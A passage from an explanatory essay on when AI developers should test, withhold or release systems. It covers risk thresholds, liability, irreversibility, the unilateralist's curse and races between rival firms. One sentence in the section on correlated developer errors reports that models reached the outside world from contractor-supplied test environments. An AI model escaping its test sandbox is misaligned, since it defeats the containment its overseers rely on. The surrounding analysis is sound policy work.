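The rule changes if the test is poor. Immediate release is better than withholding whenever λ is below (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + *L*), which is 18% in our example. If β is less than δ/(1 + δ), which is one half here, testing stops being profitable at a lower risk than immediate release does. A test that catches only 40% of unsafe systems is profitable up to a risk of 16%. The company has no reason to run this test, because it does better to release the agent at once if the risk is below 18% and to withhold it if the risk is higher. If it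 releases the agent, it learns whether the agent is safe by the end of the first period. If it tests first, it gives up a period's profit for a test that would usually miss a fault.

Improving the test so that it catches 80% of unsafe systems instead of 40% therefore has two effects. At a risk of 15%, the company now tests the agent first instead of releasing it at once, and the chance that it releases an unsafe agent falls from 15% to 3%. At a risk of 30%, the company now releases the agent if it passes the test instead of withholding it, and the chance that it releases an unsafe agent rises from zero to 6%. A better test can cause accidents if developers use it to justify releasing riskier systems. It is also doubtful that real tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, given what simulations miss.

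### The developer's interest and everyone else's

A release also affects people who have no part in the decision. Choi and colleagues let *C* be the benefit consumers get in each period from a safe system, and *D* the total harm from an unsafe one, including the developer's own cost *L*. To find the thresholds best for society, they replace the profit of 1 with 1 + *C*, and *L* with *D*.

If consumers gain as much as the company does (*C* = 1) and the total harm is 90, the two thresholds fall from 12% and 36% to about 3% and 10%:

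| Risk | Best for the developer | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Release now | Release now |
| 3% to 10% | Release now | Test first |
| 10% to 12% | Release now | Withhold |
| 12% to 36% | Test first | Withhold |
| Above 36% | Withhold | Withhold |

If the agent had a 20% chance of being unsafe, our company would test it and sell it if the test was clean. The company's expected gain would be 0.44, while society's expected loss would be 2. The company is too ready to release because it keeps half of the benefit from a safe agent but bears only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe one.

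A law could remove this gap by setting the company's liability at *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), which is 45 in the example, so that its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If the company had to pay for all 90, it would bear all of the harm for half of the benefit, and would withhold any agent with a risk above 5%. Society would do better if agents with a risk between 5% and 10% were tested and, if they passed, released.

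Developers can also be too cautious. Suppose a system might find treatments for a disease, consumers would gain nine times the developer's profit, and a failure would cause total harm of 45. The developer would still bear 9 of that harm, and if it considers only its own interest, it should withhold the system at any risk above 36%. Society would want the system tested up to a risk of 53%. Whether self-interest makes a developer too reckless or too cautious therefore depends on the product, although for the worst dangers of AI, *D* is probably far larger than anything a company could pay.

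A company's assets limit how much liability can influence its decision. If our company's assets are worth 20 periods of profit, a court can award damages worth 45, but the company can pay only 20 and will decide as if *L* were 20.

Liability also fails when the developer underestimates the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that making a developer pay for the harm it does to others leads to the right decisions if the developer shares society's beliefs about the danger, but not if it is more optimistic. In our example, a company facing the correct liability of 45 would still release at once if it believed the risk was 2% when it was 8%. A regulator could correct for this with a tax based on the company's beliefs, but it can't observe them, and the company would gain by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore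 favour a regulator that either permits release or first requires a limited trial, then uses the results to decide on wider release. That regulator wouldn't need to know what the developer believes, but our company has no outside body to review its system.

### If the developer cannot take the release back

Choi and colleagues assume that a release is reversible, meaning that the developer can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. *L* includes any harm done before the withdrawal, such as leaked passport numbers.

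Social changes can be harder to undo than a product launch. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. A developer might be able to withdraw a tutoring system within an hour but not restore the study habits it had displaced.

Reversibility matters so much in the model because it lets the developer act if it learns from release that the system is unsafe. At a risk of 20%, knowing the truth after the first period is worth λ*L*, or 1.8, because the developer avoids a second period of harm. The test is worth λβ*L*, or 1.44. Choi and colleagues note that the information from release is worth nothing if the developer can't withdraw the system.

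A small change to the formula shows the effect. Let *h* be the chance that an unsafe system released in the first period does as much harm again in the second. The threshold for immediate release becomes

λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β) + δ*h*]*L*)

In the example, the lower threshold falls from 12% when *h* is zero to 8% when *h* is one half, and to 6% when the harm is certain to continue. In that last case, even a weak test is worth running first over some range of risk, as long as β is above zero. The upper threshold stays at 36%, but only because the model ends after the second period. A developer that publishes open weights has no such end date, and should withhold them at a much lower risk than 36%.

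The same formula covers harm that nobody notices. Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe system always reveals itself in the first period. Real faults may stay hidden longer, and a developer that doesn't know about a fault will leave the system on sale. If it would notice only half of unsafe systems in time, *h* is one half and the threshold is again 8%. A developer that counts on learning from release should therefore be confident that it would notice the harm and could stop it.

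Some other assumptions matter less. If the test wrongly failed one safe system in ten, the thresholds would move only from 12% and 36% to about 13% and 33%. The model also assumes that a system that fails its test can't be repaired and so earns nothing. But in practice OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within two months, and a developer that can repair a fault may benefit from testing even a system with a risk above 36%.

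Raising δ, the weight on the future, from 1 to 3 raises the threshold for immediate release from 12% to 22%, so a developer that cares more about the future should take more risk now. The reason is that an unsafe system that passes the test does harm throughout the second period, which now counts three times as much, while an early release confines the harm to the first. If a failure instead does the same total harm whenever it occurs, the threshold is 1/(1 + β*L*), or 12%, whatever the value of δ. That assumption seems better for a one-off accident.

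### Whether anything is learned by waiting

A developer that waits without testing learns nothing in this model. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead assume that society becomes more confident that a new technology is safe with every year that passes without a disaster, however few industries have adopted it. They model a whole economy in which industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to go back.

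They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. In their worked example, the chance that there will ever be a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then can't switch back. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the 20% to about 8%, and 40 would lower it to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

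Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capability, so faster improvement also makes a disaster worse. And when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay loses little of it. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, they find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

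These figures describe how fast an economy should adopt a general technology and rest on illustrative parameters, so they aren't a reason for a single developer to wait 40 years. They do show that waiting can be valuable for a long time if people learn about the technology without using it.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better, because delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harms. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, mentions misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess outside a real market.

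Both arguments can be right about different harms. Our company can use a copied website to test whether its agent confuses dates, and delay is useful while it runs those tests. But another six months of the same simulation would not show how criminals would respond to a million customers' agents. A developer that wants to justify a delay should be able to say what it expects to learn in that time, and how.

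In an earlier article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit the damage. Gans does not recommend releasing everything to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues study how large such experiments should be. In their model, a trial with more users is more likely to reveal the danger, but each additional user raises that chance by less than the one before.

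Suppose that a trial with 10,000 users would certainly settle the question, and that the chance of settling it is proportional to the square root of the number of users. A trial with 100 users then has a 10% chance of settling it, and one with 2,500 has a 50% chance. The first few users raise the chance so much that some trial is always worthwhile when a full release would be too risky. This result depends on the researchers leaving out the fixed cost of running a trial.

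They also find that the developer will recruit more users than society would want, because it doesn't count most of the harm the trial does to others and may underestimate the danger. Under the square-root rule, if the developer's ratio of expected gain to cost is twice society's, it would choose a trial four times as large. A developer that presents a bigger pilot as extra caution may therefore be exposing too many people.

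Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of such a trial. The project fits only partly, because Anthropic's main aim was to help defenders.

### Where the four options fit

Withholding has a payoff of zero in the model, which is too simple because a withheld system can still cause harm or earn money inside the company. Simulation is the closest match to the test.

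A monitored pilot is a small release that also serves as a test. At a 20% risk, releasing our agent to everyone for one period has an expected payoff of −1, so a pilot with 1% of the customers would have an expected payoff of about −0.01. If the pilot raised the share of unsafe agents that the company catches from 80% to 81%, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.018, which is more than the pilot's own expected loss. This assumes that harm is proportional to the number of customers. That is roughly true of wrong tickets, but an agent that breaks into an airline's computers may need only one customer to do its full harm.

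Staged permissions work mainly by lowering *L*. Suppose an agent that only fills in forms earns half as much as one that also makes payments, and its failures cost the company a tenth as much. Relative to profit, *L* falls from 9 to 1.8, and the threshold for immediate release rises from 12% to 41%. At a 20% risk, the company could then release the form-filling agent immediately and test the version that makes payments before releasing it.

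A limit on scale also helps when nobody knows how much a developer will learn from a trial. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that the regulation with the best worst-case outcome, across all the ways a developer might learn, is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments. The quota is the part our company could impose on itself. A maximum of 50 customers would limit the damage even if the company learned nothing from the pilot.

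### What the company can estimate

Our company can estimate its profit fairly well from the prices pilot customers pay, and it knows how long a test takes. It can work out what an ordinary failure costs in refunds and compensation. It can also measure β by planting faults and counting how many its tests catch, but only for the kinds of fault it has thought of.

The company mostly has to guess at λ, the chance that the agent has a fault serious enough to make it unsafe at all. A run of clean bookings only puts an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to fail on similar bookings. The company also has to guess at the cost of a catastrophe and the benefit to consumers. The total harm *D* is the hardest to estimate, because most of it would fall on people the company has never dealt with.

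A rough guess at λ is enough for this rule, since every value between 12% and 36% leads to the same decision. The rule is much more sensitive to *L*. If a failure might cost 90 times the profit instead of nine, the thresholds fall to about 1% and 5%.

A company that can't estimate the cost of a failure can instead calculate how large it would have to be to justify waiting. If a failure costs the same whenever it happens, waiting is worthwhile when *L* exceeds (1 − λ)/(λβ). With a 1% risk and a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, that is about 124 times the profit the company would earn while the test runs. If a month's test means giving up $50,000, our company should wait if a failure would cost it more than about $6.2 million. If customers gain as much as the company does, the test is worth the delay for society when the total harm from a failure would exceed about $12.4 million. The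 founders can probably say whether a serious leak of passport numbers would cost more than that, even if they can't estimate the cost itself.

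## How the number of developers affects the chance of a mistaken release

The rule for a single developer assumes that only our company could release such a system. If several companies could, a harmful system comes out as soon as one of them misjudges it. The chance of a mistaken release therefore grows with the number of companies, even if each is as careful as ours. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

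For example, in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, imported one or two dozen rabbits from Europe for hunting, and reportedly said that they could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and had not, but it took only one person to do it, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when nobody is greedy. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for the world and is as likely to underestimate the value of a release as to overestimate it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a separate problem, the commercial pressure to race when the winner keeps the gains but everyone would suffer a catastrophe.

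### One favourable misjudgement is enough

Suppose four developers each have a model that is good at biology, and each could publish its weights. The models are so alike that it doesn't matter which one is published. Publication would help both vaccine researchers and people who want to make a pathogen. Let *V* be the true value of publication to the world, which is negative if the harm outweighs the benefit. No developer knows *V*. Each has an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

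If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, a developer publishes a harmful model with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom and colleagues assume that developers' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If *V*, the true value of publishing, is −1, a developer publishes only when its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

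| Developers | Slightly harmful (*V* = −0.5) | Harmful (*V* = −1) | Very harmful (*V* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |

The last column is reassuring only if developers' errors stay small compared with the harm. If nobody has much data on a danger and the typical error is twice as large, the middle column gives the chances that a very harmful model is released by mistake.

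Extra developers also make the release of a good model more likely. A single developer would wrongly withhold a model worth +1 about 16% of the time. With four, the model would be withheld only if all of them were too pessimistic, which happens less than once in 1,000 cases. Whether the model is good or harmful, the most optimistic developer decides if it is released, whatever the average opinion.

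One developer's restraint helps less when there are many others. If one of the four decides never to publish, the chance that a model worth −1 comes out falls from 50% to 40%. If one of ten does so, it falls only from 82% to 79%.

If any one person can block a decision, the same arithmetic makes mistaken rejections more likely. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would let each of several senior leaders veto a training run. If three leaders each wrongly reject a good run 16% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will block about 40% of good runs. That may be acceptable if a bad run could do enormous damage, but it gives leaders a reason to compare evidence before they vote.

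### Raising the bar without talking to anyone

A developer that can't consult the others can still allow for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the method from auctions, where the winner often overpays because the highest estimate wins. Experienced bidders therefore offer less than their own estimate. In the same way, a developer should ask what the release is worth on the assumption that everyone else has declined. The developer's choice matters only in that case, because it makes no difference if someone else releases anyway.

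An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) has a simple example in which each developer's test shows a green or red light and is right 75% of the time. If good and bad systems are equally common, a lone developer that sees green can be 75% confident that its system is good. If there are four developers, and the other three would have released on green but did not, they must all have seen red. One green light and three red ones give odds of 3 × (1/3)³, or 1 to 9, that the system is good, which is a chance of only 10%.

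When estimates are on a continuous scale, the developer can set a higher threshold for release. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of possible releases also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should release when its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two developers and to 1 with four. A developer that estimates the value at 0.7 should therefore release if it has one rival, but not if it has three.

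If all four developers use the bar of 1, the chance that at least one of them releases a model worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. But the chance that none of them releases a model worth +1 rises from almost zero to 6%.

This rule is hard to apply because the developer needs to know how many others could release the system and has to assume that they are using the same rule. A company can't easily count its rivals' unreleased models. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can make such calculations in practice, or reduce the value of a real decision to one number.

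A developer can still follow the general advice, as long as it considers why other developers haven't released similar systems. If no rival has finished a flight-booking agent, the lack of a release is no evidence about whether our company's agent is safe. But if two rivals finished similar agents and shelved them after testing, our company should want to know what they found before it trusts its own good results.

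### Pooling evidence, voting and letting one party decide

Developers that can talk to one another have better ways to reduce the chance of a mistaken release. The table compares these methods for four developers with independent errors of the same size as before.

| Rule | A release worth −1 goes ahead | A release worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each trusts its own estimate | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Each uses a bar of 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
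| One developer decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| At least three of the four must agree | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| All average their estimates | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Having more developers helps if they pool their evidence, because averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error. But pooling takes time, and the developers may not know who else has a similar system. They may also still disagree after seeing the same facts. If they are deciding whether to publish dangerous knowledge, sharing it with everyone concerned may cause the harm they are trying to avoid.

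Voting is less demanding, because developers keep their own opinions and agree only to act on the group's. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Developers that can't hold a vote can each imagine one, and release only if they think most of the others would approve. This helps even if they guess badly, as long as the most optimistic developer realises how unusual its opinion is.

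In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. This is an encouraging precedent for AI developers, although they compete for customers and investors and would probably find such a pause harder to keep.

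The result also depends on who votes. If only developers with a finished system can vote, the result will lean towards release, because companies that thought the system too dangerous to build have no vote. Millions of people who would bear the consequences have no vote either. A developer that intends to release its system whatever the result has a poor claim to influence the others' decisions.

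If one party decides for the whole group, the number of developers no longer affects the chance of a mistaken release, even if that party is no wiser than the rest. Bostrom and colleagues show this with an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may act, which gives a 16% chance of a mistake, the same as with a single developer. A public body would be a more acceptable choice than someone picked by height, and the group could also defer to existing laws. But national laws only partly solve the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of a release may be the one that permits it.

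The 2013 version of the paper includes a further objection, that rules like these may help groups that already have too much power. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. An agreement among leading AI developers about when to release their systems could protect the public or just protect the developers from competition. The agreement would be easier to trust if the developers published their reasons and let outsiders take part.

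### Whether people adjust when others can act

Experiments suggest that people don't raise their bar for acting enough by themselves. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone who could impose a risky event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

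Participants often imposed the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also sometimes held back when the event looked worthwhile, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome. The first tendency was usually stronger, so groups imposed the event too often. The fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

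Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer simulation of one of the games. In the game, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open box B if at least one player insists on it, and otherwise opens box A. Each player decides in advance how reliable a hint must be to act on, then gets a private hint about where the prize is, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%.

According to Baldava's approximation of the study's data, players in a group of three required an average reliability of about 76%, close to the best threshold of 75%. Players in a group of 40 required about 77%, well below the best threshold of about 96%. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased the required reliability by about four percentage points. If all 40 players used a threshold of 77%, they would wrongly open box B in about 89% of the rounds in which the prize was in box A, compared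 with about 6% at a threshold of 96%.

If developers behave like these players, a few large companies that know the stakes are high may be reasonably cautious, but many smaller ones publishing open weights probably won't be. Unlike a player in a game for a dollar, though, a company usually involves several people in a release decision. They can discuss the evidence and share the blame, and the company may have much more to gain from going ahead.

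### Objections to the curse

Some critics say that the curse affects only people who reason badly. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that if everyone simply followed their own evidence, each person would do better by not doing so, because the others' inaction would be strong evidence against acting. Rational people would therefore not behave as the formula assumes.

But if everyone concludes from this that they should never act, the absence of a release stops being evidence, and each person has reason to trust their own judgement again. One solution is for each developer to act on favourable evidence only some of the time. With the 75% lights and four developers, the best shared strategy is to release on 53% of green lights. A bad system is then released 43% of the time, compared with 68% if everyone always releases on green. As the number of developers grows, the chance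 of releasing a bad system levels off at about 42% if they adjust their shared strategy to stay optimal, but approaches 100% if everyone always releases on green.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that such a strategy is stable. He assumes that the agents have the same goals, are equally likely to see each piece of evidence and can't communicate. A small change of strategy by one of *n* identical agents has one *n*th of the effect of the same change by all of them. If they can't improve the result by all changing together, none of them can improve it by changing alone, so nobody would need to enforce the strategy.

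The critics are right that more developers need not make disaster almost certain, but their solution leads to more mistakes than letting one developer decide or taking a vote. In the example, the four rational developers also withhold 13% of good systems, which brings their overall error rate to 28%. One of them deciding alone would be wrong in 25% of cases, and a majority vote among three would be wrong in 16%. The critics' result also depends on people reasoning in a way that most of Lewis and colleagues' participants did not, and on competing companies having the same goals.

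Armstrong later raised a more practical objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepts the theory but argues that society has often already dealt with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but may have side effects should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage, because later stages exist to find such dangers. Markets also benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people expect to fail.

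He thinks the curse still matters for rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated areas, and new technologies. In 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three. His malaria example doesn't help our company much, because a developer without an outside reviewer has no such later stage.

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues from history that acting alone has done far more good than harm, and cites Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as examples of people whose independence benefited others. In Hornbein's view, loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further. Hornbein would prefer that people who want to stop an action argue about its specific harms.

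Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done more harm than good in the past. In the 2013 version, they call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to advise Galileo to obey the Church. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. If so, the principle would be better advice today in fields that reward people for being first.

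Each side may be right about different people at an AI company. An employee who warns the public about a dangerous model risks dismissal, and OpenAI's former safety researchers said their colleagues had become afraid to speak. Telling employees to defer to the majority would strengthen a pressure to stay silent that is already too strong. But a chief executive deciding whether to release the same model faces pressure from customers and investors to go ahead. A rule that made the executive more cautious would counter this existing bias towards release.

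### How well the model fits AI developers

The model assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it, but AI systems differ in safety. The formula can allow for this by giving each developer its own chance of releasing a harmful system:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_*N*)

Suppose three careful developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a harmful system and a careless one has a 40% chance. The chance of at least one harmful release is 49%. Eliminating the three careful developers' risk would lower it only to 40%, while making the careless one as careful as the others would lower it to 19%. A regulator or an industry group should therefore spend most of its effort on the least careful developer, even though the more careful ones are usually more willing to take part.

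The harm from a release can also depend on earlier releases. Once one developer has released a system with a dangerous ability, a second release of the same ability may add little harm, as when others reproduced GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. But developers releasing different systems can each cause a separate accident, and the chance of at least one accident then understates the expected damage.

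The unilateralist's curse is milder when developers can withdraw what they release. Bostrom and colleagues warn that it doesn't disappear, since the harm may come before anyone notices it. For AI, having many developers is therefore most worrying when they release open weights, because they can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

Developers' errors are probably not independent, because developers use similar training methods and tests, and sometimes the same contractors. For example, the contractor Irregular supplied test environments from which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached the outside world. If all four developers made exactly the same error, the chance of publishing the model worth −1 would be 16%, the same as with one developer. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 37%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent.

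Shared errors also make the remedies less effective. Averaging four estimates reduces the chance of publishing this model to 2.3% if the errors are independent, but only to about 10% if their correlation is 0.5. So before our company treats a rival's good results as reassurance, it should ask whether the rival tested its agent in a different way.

Developers can underestimate their combined risk even when each limits its release to a small pilot. If ten developers each run a pilot with a 1% chance of serious harm, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one pilot causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With 50 pilots, it is 39%. To keep the combined risk of ten pilots at 1%, each developer would have to reduce its risk to about 0.1%.

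If all ten systems have the same hidden fault, the chance of any serious harm could be as low as 1%, but that harm would occur in all ten pilots. The expected number of harmful pilots is 0.1 in both cases. Developers can reduce that number by sharing results and running fewer pilots. If one company discovers that its agent gives passport numbers to fake airline websites, the other nine can test for that fault in simulation before exposing their own customers, but only if the first company tells them. Without an outside reviewer, there may be nobody to require it to do so.

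## How rivals change the timing of release

A developer whose rivals have similar systems has to consider what they will do while it waits. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. A company that rushes out a powerful system may cause a catastrophe, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. He compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger every runner. He thinks careful developers should deploy only when a catastrophe is unlikely, but should then do so quickly, because safe systems can help defend against dangerous ones, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws.

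Whether a delay makes the world safer depends on how much it helps careless rivals. As an invented example, suppose a careful company and a careless one are competing for the lead, and the leader's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful company leads and a 20% chance if the careless one does. If the careless company has a 30% chance of leading, the overall risk is 9.5%. Now suppose the careful company pauses for more tests, which cut the risk from its system to 2%. If the pause raises the careless company's chance of leading to 40%, the overall risk falls slightly, to 9.2%. If it raises that chance to 60%, the overall risk rises to 12.8%. The pause reduces the overall risk only if the careless company's chance of leading stays below about 42%. A company that cites careless rivals as its reason to hurry should therefore be able to estimate how much a delay would help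 them.

### A second developer in the model

The thresholds for a single developer came from a model in which our company had the market to itself. Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Each firm either releases in the first period or tests during that period and decides in the second whether to release. If both sell at the same time, they split the market, along with the profit from a safe system and the loss from an unsafe one.

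Two new quantities matter. One is the first-mover advantage: a firm that releases a safe system first keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other firm arrives. The other is the correlation ρ between the two firms' risks, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if both systems are safe or both unsafe. If each system is unsafe with probability λ, then

- both are unsafe with probability λ² + ρλ(1 − λ)
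- ours alone is unsafe with probability λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ), and so is the rival's alone
- both are safe with probability (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

With λ = 20% and ρ = 0.5, both systems would be safe in 720 of 1,000 such pairs, both would be unsafe in 120, and only one would be unsafe in 160 (80 for each firm).

If the safety of the two companies' agents is correlated, our company can learn from its rival's release. Suppose our company tests its booking agent while the rival releases a similar one, and the test catches 80% of unsafe agents and passes every safe one. In 800 of 1,000 such pairs, the rival's agent proves safe. Ours is also safe in 720 of those and unsafe in 80, of which the test misses 16. If our agent passes, the risk that it is unsafe is 16 in 736, or about 2%. In the other 200 pairs, the rival's agent proves unsafe. Ours is safe in 80 of those and unsafe in 120, of which the test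 misses 24. If our agent passes, the risk is then 24 in 104, or about 23%.

| What our company has seen | Risk that its agent is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| Its own clean test | 5% |
| Its own clean test, and the rival's release proves safe | 2% |
| Its own clean test, and the rival's release proves unsafe | 23% |

In the last case our company is more worried than it was before it tested anything, even though its agent passed. Passing would have outweighed the bad news if the test caught more than about 83% of unsafe agents.

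Choi and colleagues assume that firms keep their test results private, but firms could learn much of this from shared results, without a release. In their model a safe system never fails a test, so if a rival announced that its system had failed, our company would learn exactly as much as it would from a harmful release, without anyone being hurt. If both firms' systems passed, our company's risk would fall to 2.7%, nearly as low as after a safe release. OpenAI's account of why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra was useful to other developers in this way, though it would have been more useful with the scores. Sharing results could also have side effects, since economists who study such contests have found that disclosure can either reduce or worsen a premature rush.

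### A race to release too early

If a failure costs nine times what a safe agent earns in a period, as in the single-developer example, then at a 20% risk both firms still test before releasing, however large the head start. If a failure costs each firm only six times that profit, a lone developer would still test before releasing, but with two firms the decision depends on how much of the market the first to release keeps. The table shows each firm's expected profit, with both periods weighted equally and the same risks and test as before.

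| Share the early firm keeps | Releases, rival waits | Waits, rival waits | Releases, rival releases | Waits, rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | Both wait |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Both wait or both release |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | Both release |

At 90%, each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and earn slightly less than if both had waited. The public loses much more, because the chance that at least one firm releases an unsafe agent rises from about 8% to 28%. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

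At 75%, neither firm wants to release first, but each would rather release than be left behind. Fear of being left behind can then start a race that neither wants, and a rumour that the rival is about to launch might be enough to trigger it.

Even a perfect test doesn't prevent a race. With a perfect test, releasing early gains a firm no information, so the only reason to do it is the head start, which is worth

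δ × (chance that both systems are safe) × (*k* − ½)

where δ is the weight on the second period. If a failure costs five times a period's profit, a firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. With *k* at 90%, the head start is worth 0.72 × 0.4, or 0.29. Both firms would skip a test that was certain to catch every unsafe agent.

The formula also shows why a race is more likely when the rivals' systems are similar. The head start benefits a firm only if its rival arrives later with a safe system, which happens more often when the two systems tend to be safe together. At a cost of 5.5, releasing alone loses 0.3 in the first period. The head start is worth 0.26 if the risks are independent, which is too little to offset that loss. It is worth 0.32 if they are perfectly correlated, so each firm then releases whatever it expects the other to do.

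### Waiting for the rival to go first

Correlation can also have the opposite effect. If the two agents are so alike that one is safe exactly when the other is, our company can wait and learn from its rival's release whether its own agent is safe. Suppose the failure cost is again six, the early share is only 60%, and correlation is perfect. If the rival releases, our company earns 0.32 by waiting and 0.20 by releasing too. If the rival waits, our company earns 0.18 by waiting too and 0.08 by releasing first. So both companies wait, although each would have earned 0.20 if both had released.

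With a weaker test that catches only 60% of unsafe agents, waiting together is worth almost nothing, and one firm goes ahead. It earns 0.08, while the firm that follows earns 0.32.

A race is therefore likely when the head start is large, the danger is moderate and the firm's own test is good enough that it would learn little more from watching a rival. Firms tend to wait when the head start is small, the systems are very similar and the test is too weak to rely on. In the case Choi and colleagues work out most fully, a failure costs as much as one period's profit and the risk is above 50%. Leaving aside races that start from fear of missing out, a race can arise at a 60% risk only if the firm that releases early would keep more than 75% of the market. Above a 73% risk, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

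Waiting for the other firm to release first mainly hurts the firms themselves. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to the public would be very large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if no firm releases in the first period, so racing to release is a more dangerous mistake than waiting.

### How much depends on the assumptions

First-mover advantages may be smaller than AI companies believe. Choi and colleagues expect these advantages to come from user data that improves the product, internal models that speed up work on the next one, and customers' reluctance to switch once an agent has adapted to their habits. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they cite arguments that these benefits often outweigh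 the head start. Our company could ask its pilot customers whether, after six months of using a rival's agent, they would switch to a better one. If most would, releasing second should do the company little harm.

The model also halves a firm's loss when both firms sell. This is reasonable for wrong tickets, since each firm has half the customers, but doubtful for a disaster that a single customer's agent could cause. In the example with a 90% share, if each firm bore the full loss from its own unsafe agent, releasing at the same time would give each an expected loss of 0.36, and at least one would prefer to wait.

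Higher liability can also end the race. If a failure cost eight times a period's profit instead of six, both firms would wait even if the first to release kept 90% of the market. Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the head start, for instance through public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader. But their model covers only releases that a firm can withdraw, which excludes published weights. They think direct regulation based on risk may be justified where these measures fall short.

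### The argument from marginal risk

A developer may say that its release would add little danger because others already offer something similar. This added danger is called marginal risk. Releasing the full-sized GPT-2, for example, carried little marginal risk once others had published a model of the same size.

The argument that a release adds little risk because people could use a rival's system instead is sound when that system has the same dangerous ability, the same people can get it at a similar cost, and nobody can withdraw it. The argument is weaker if the rival's system is expensive, refuses most harmful requests or might soon be withdrawn, and weaker still if that system doesn't exist yet.

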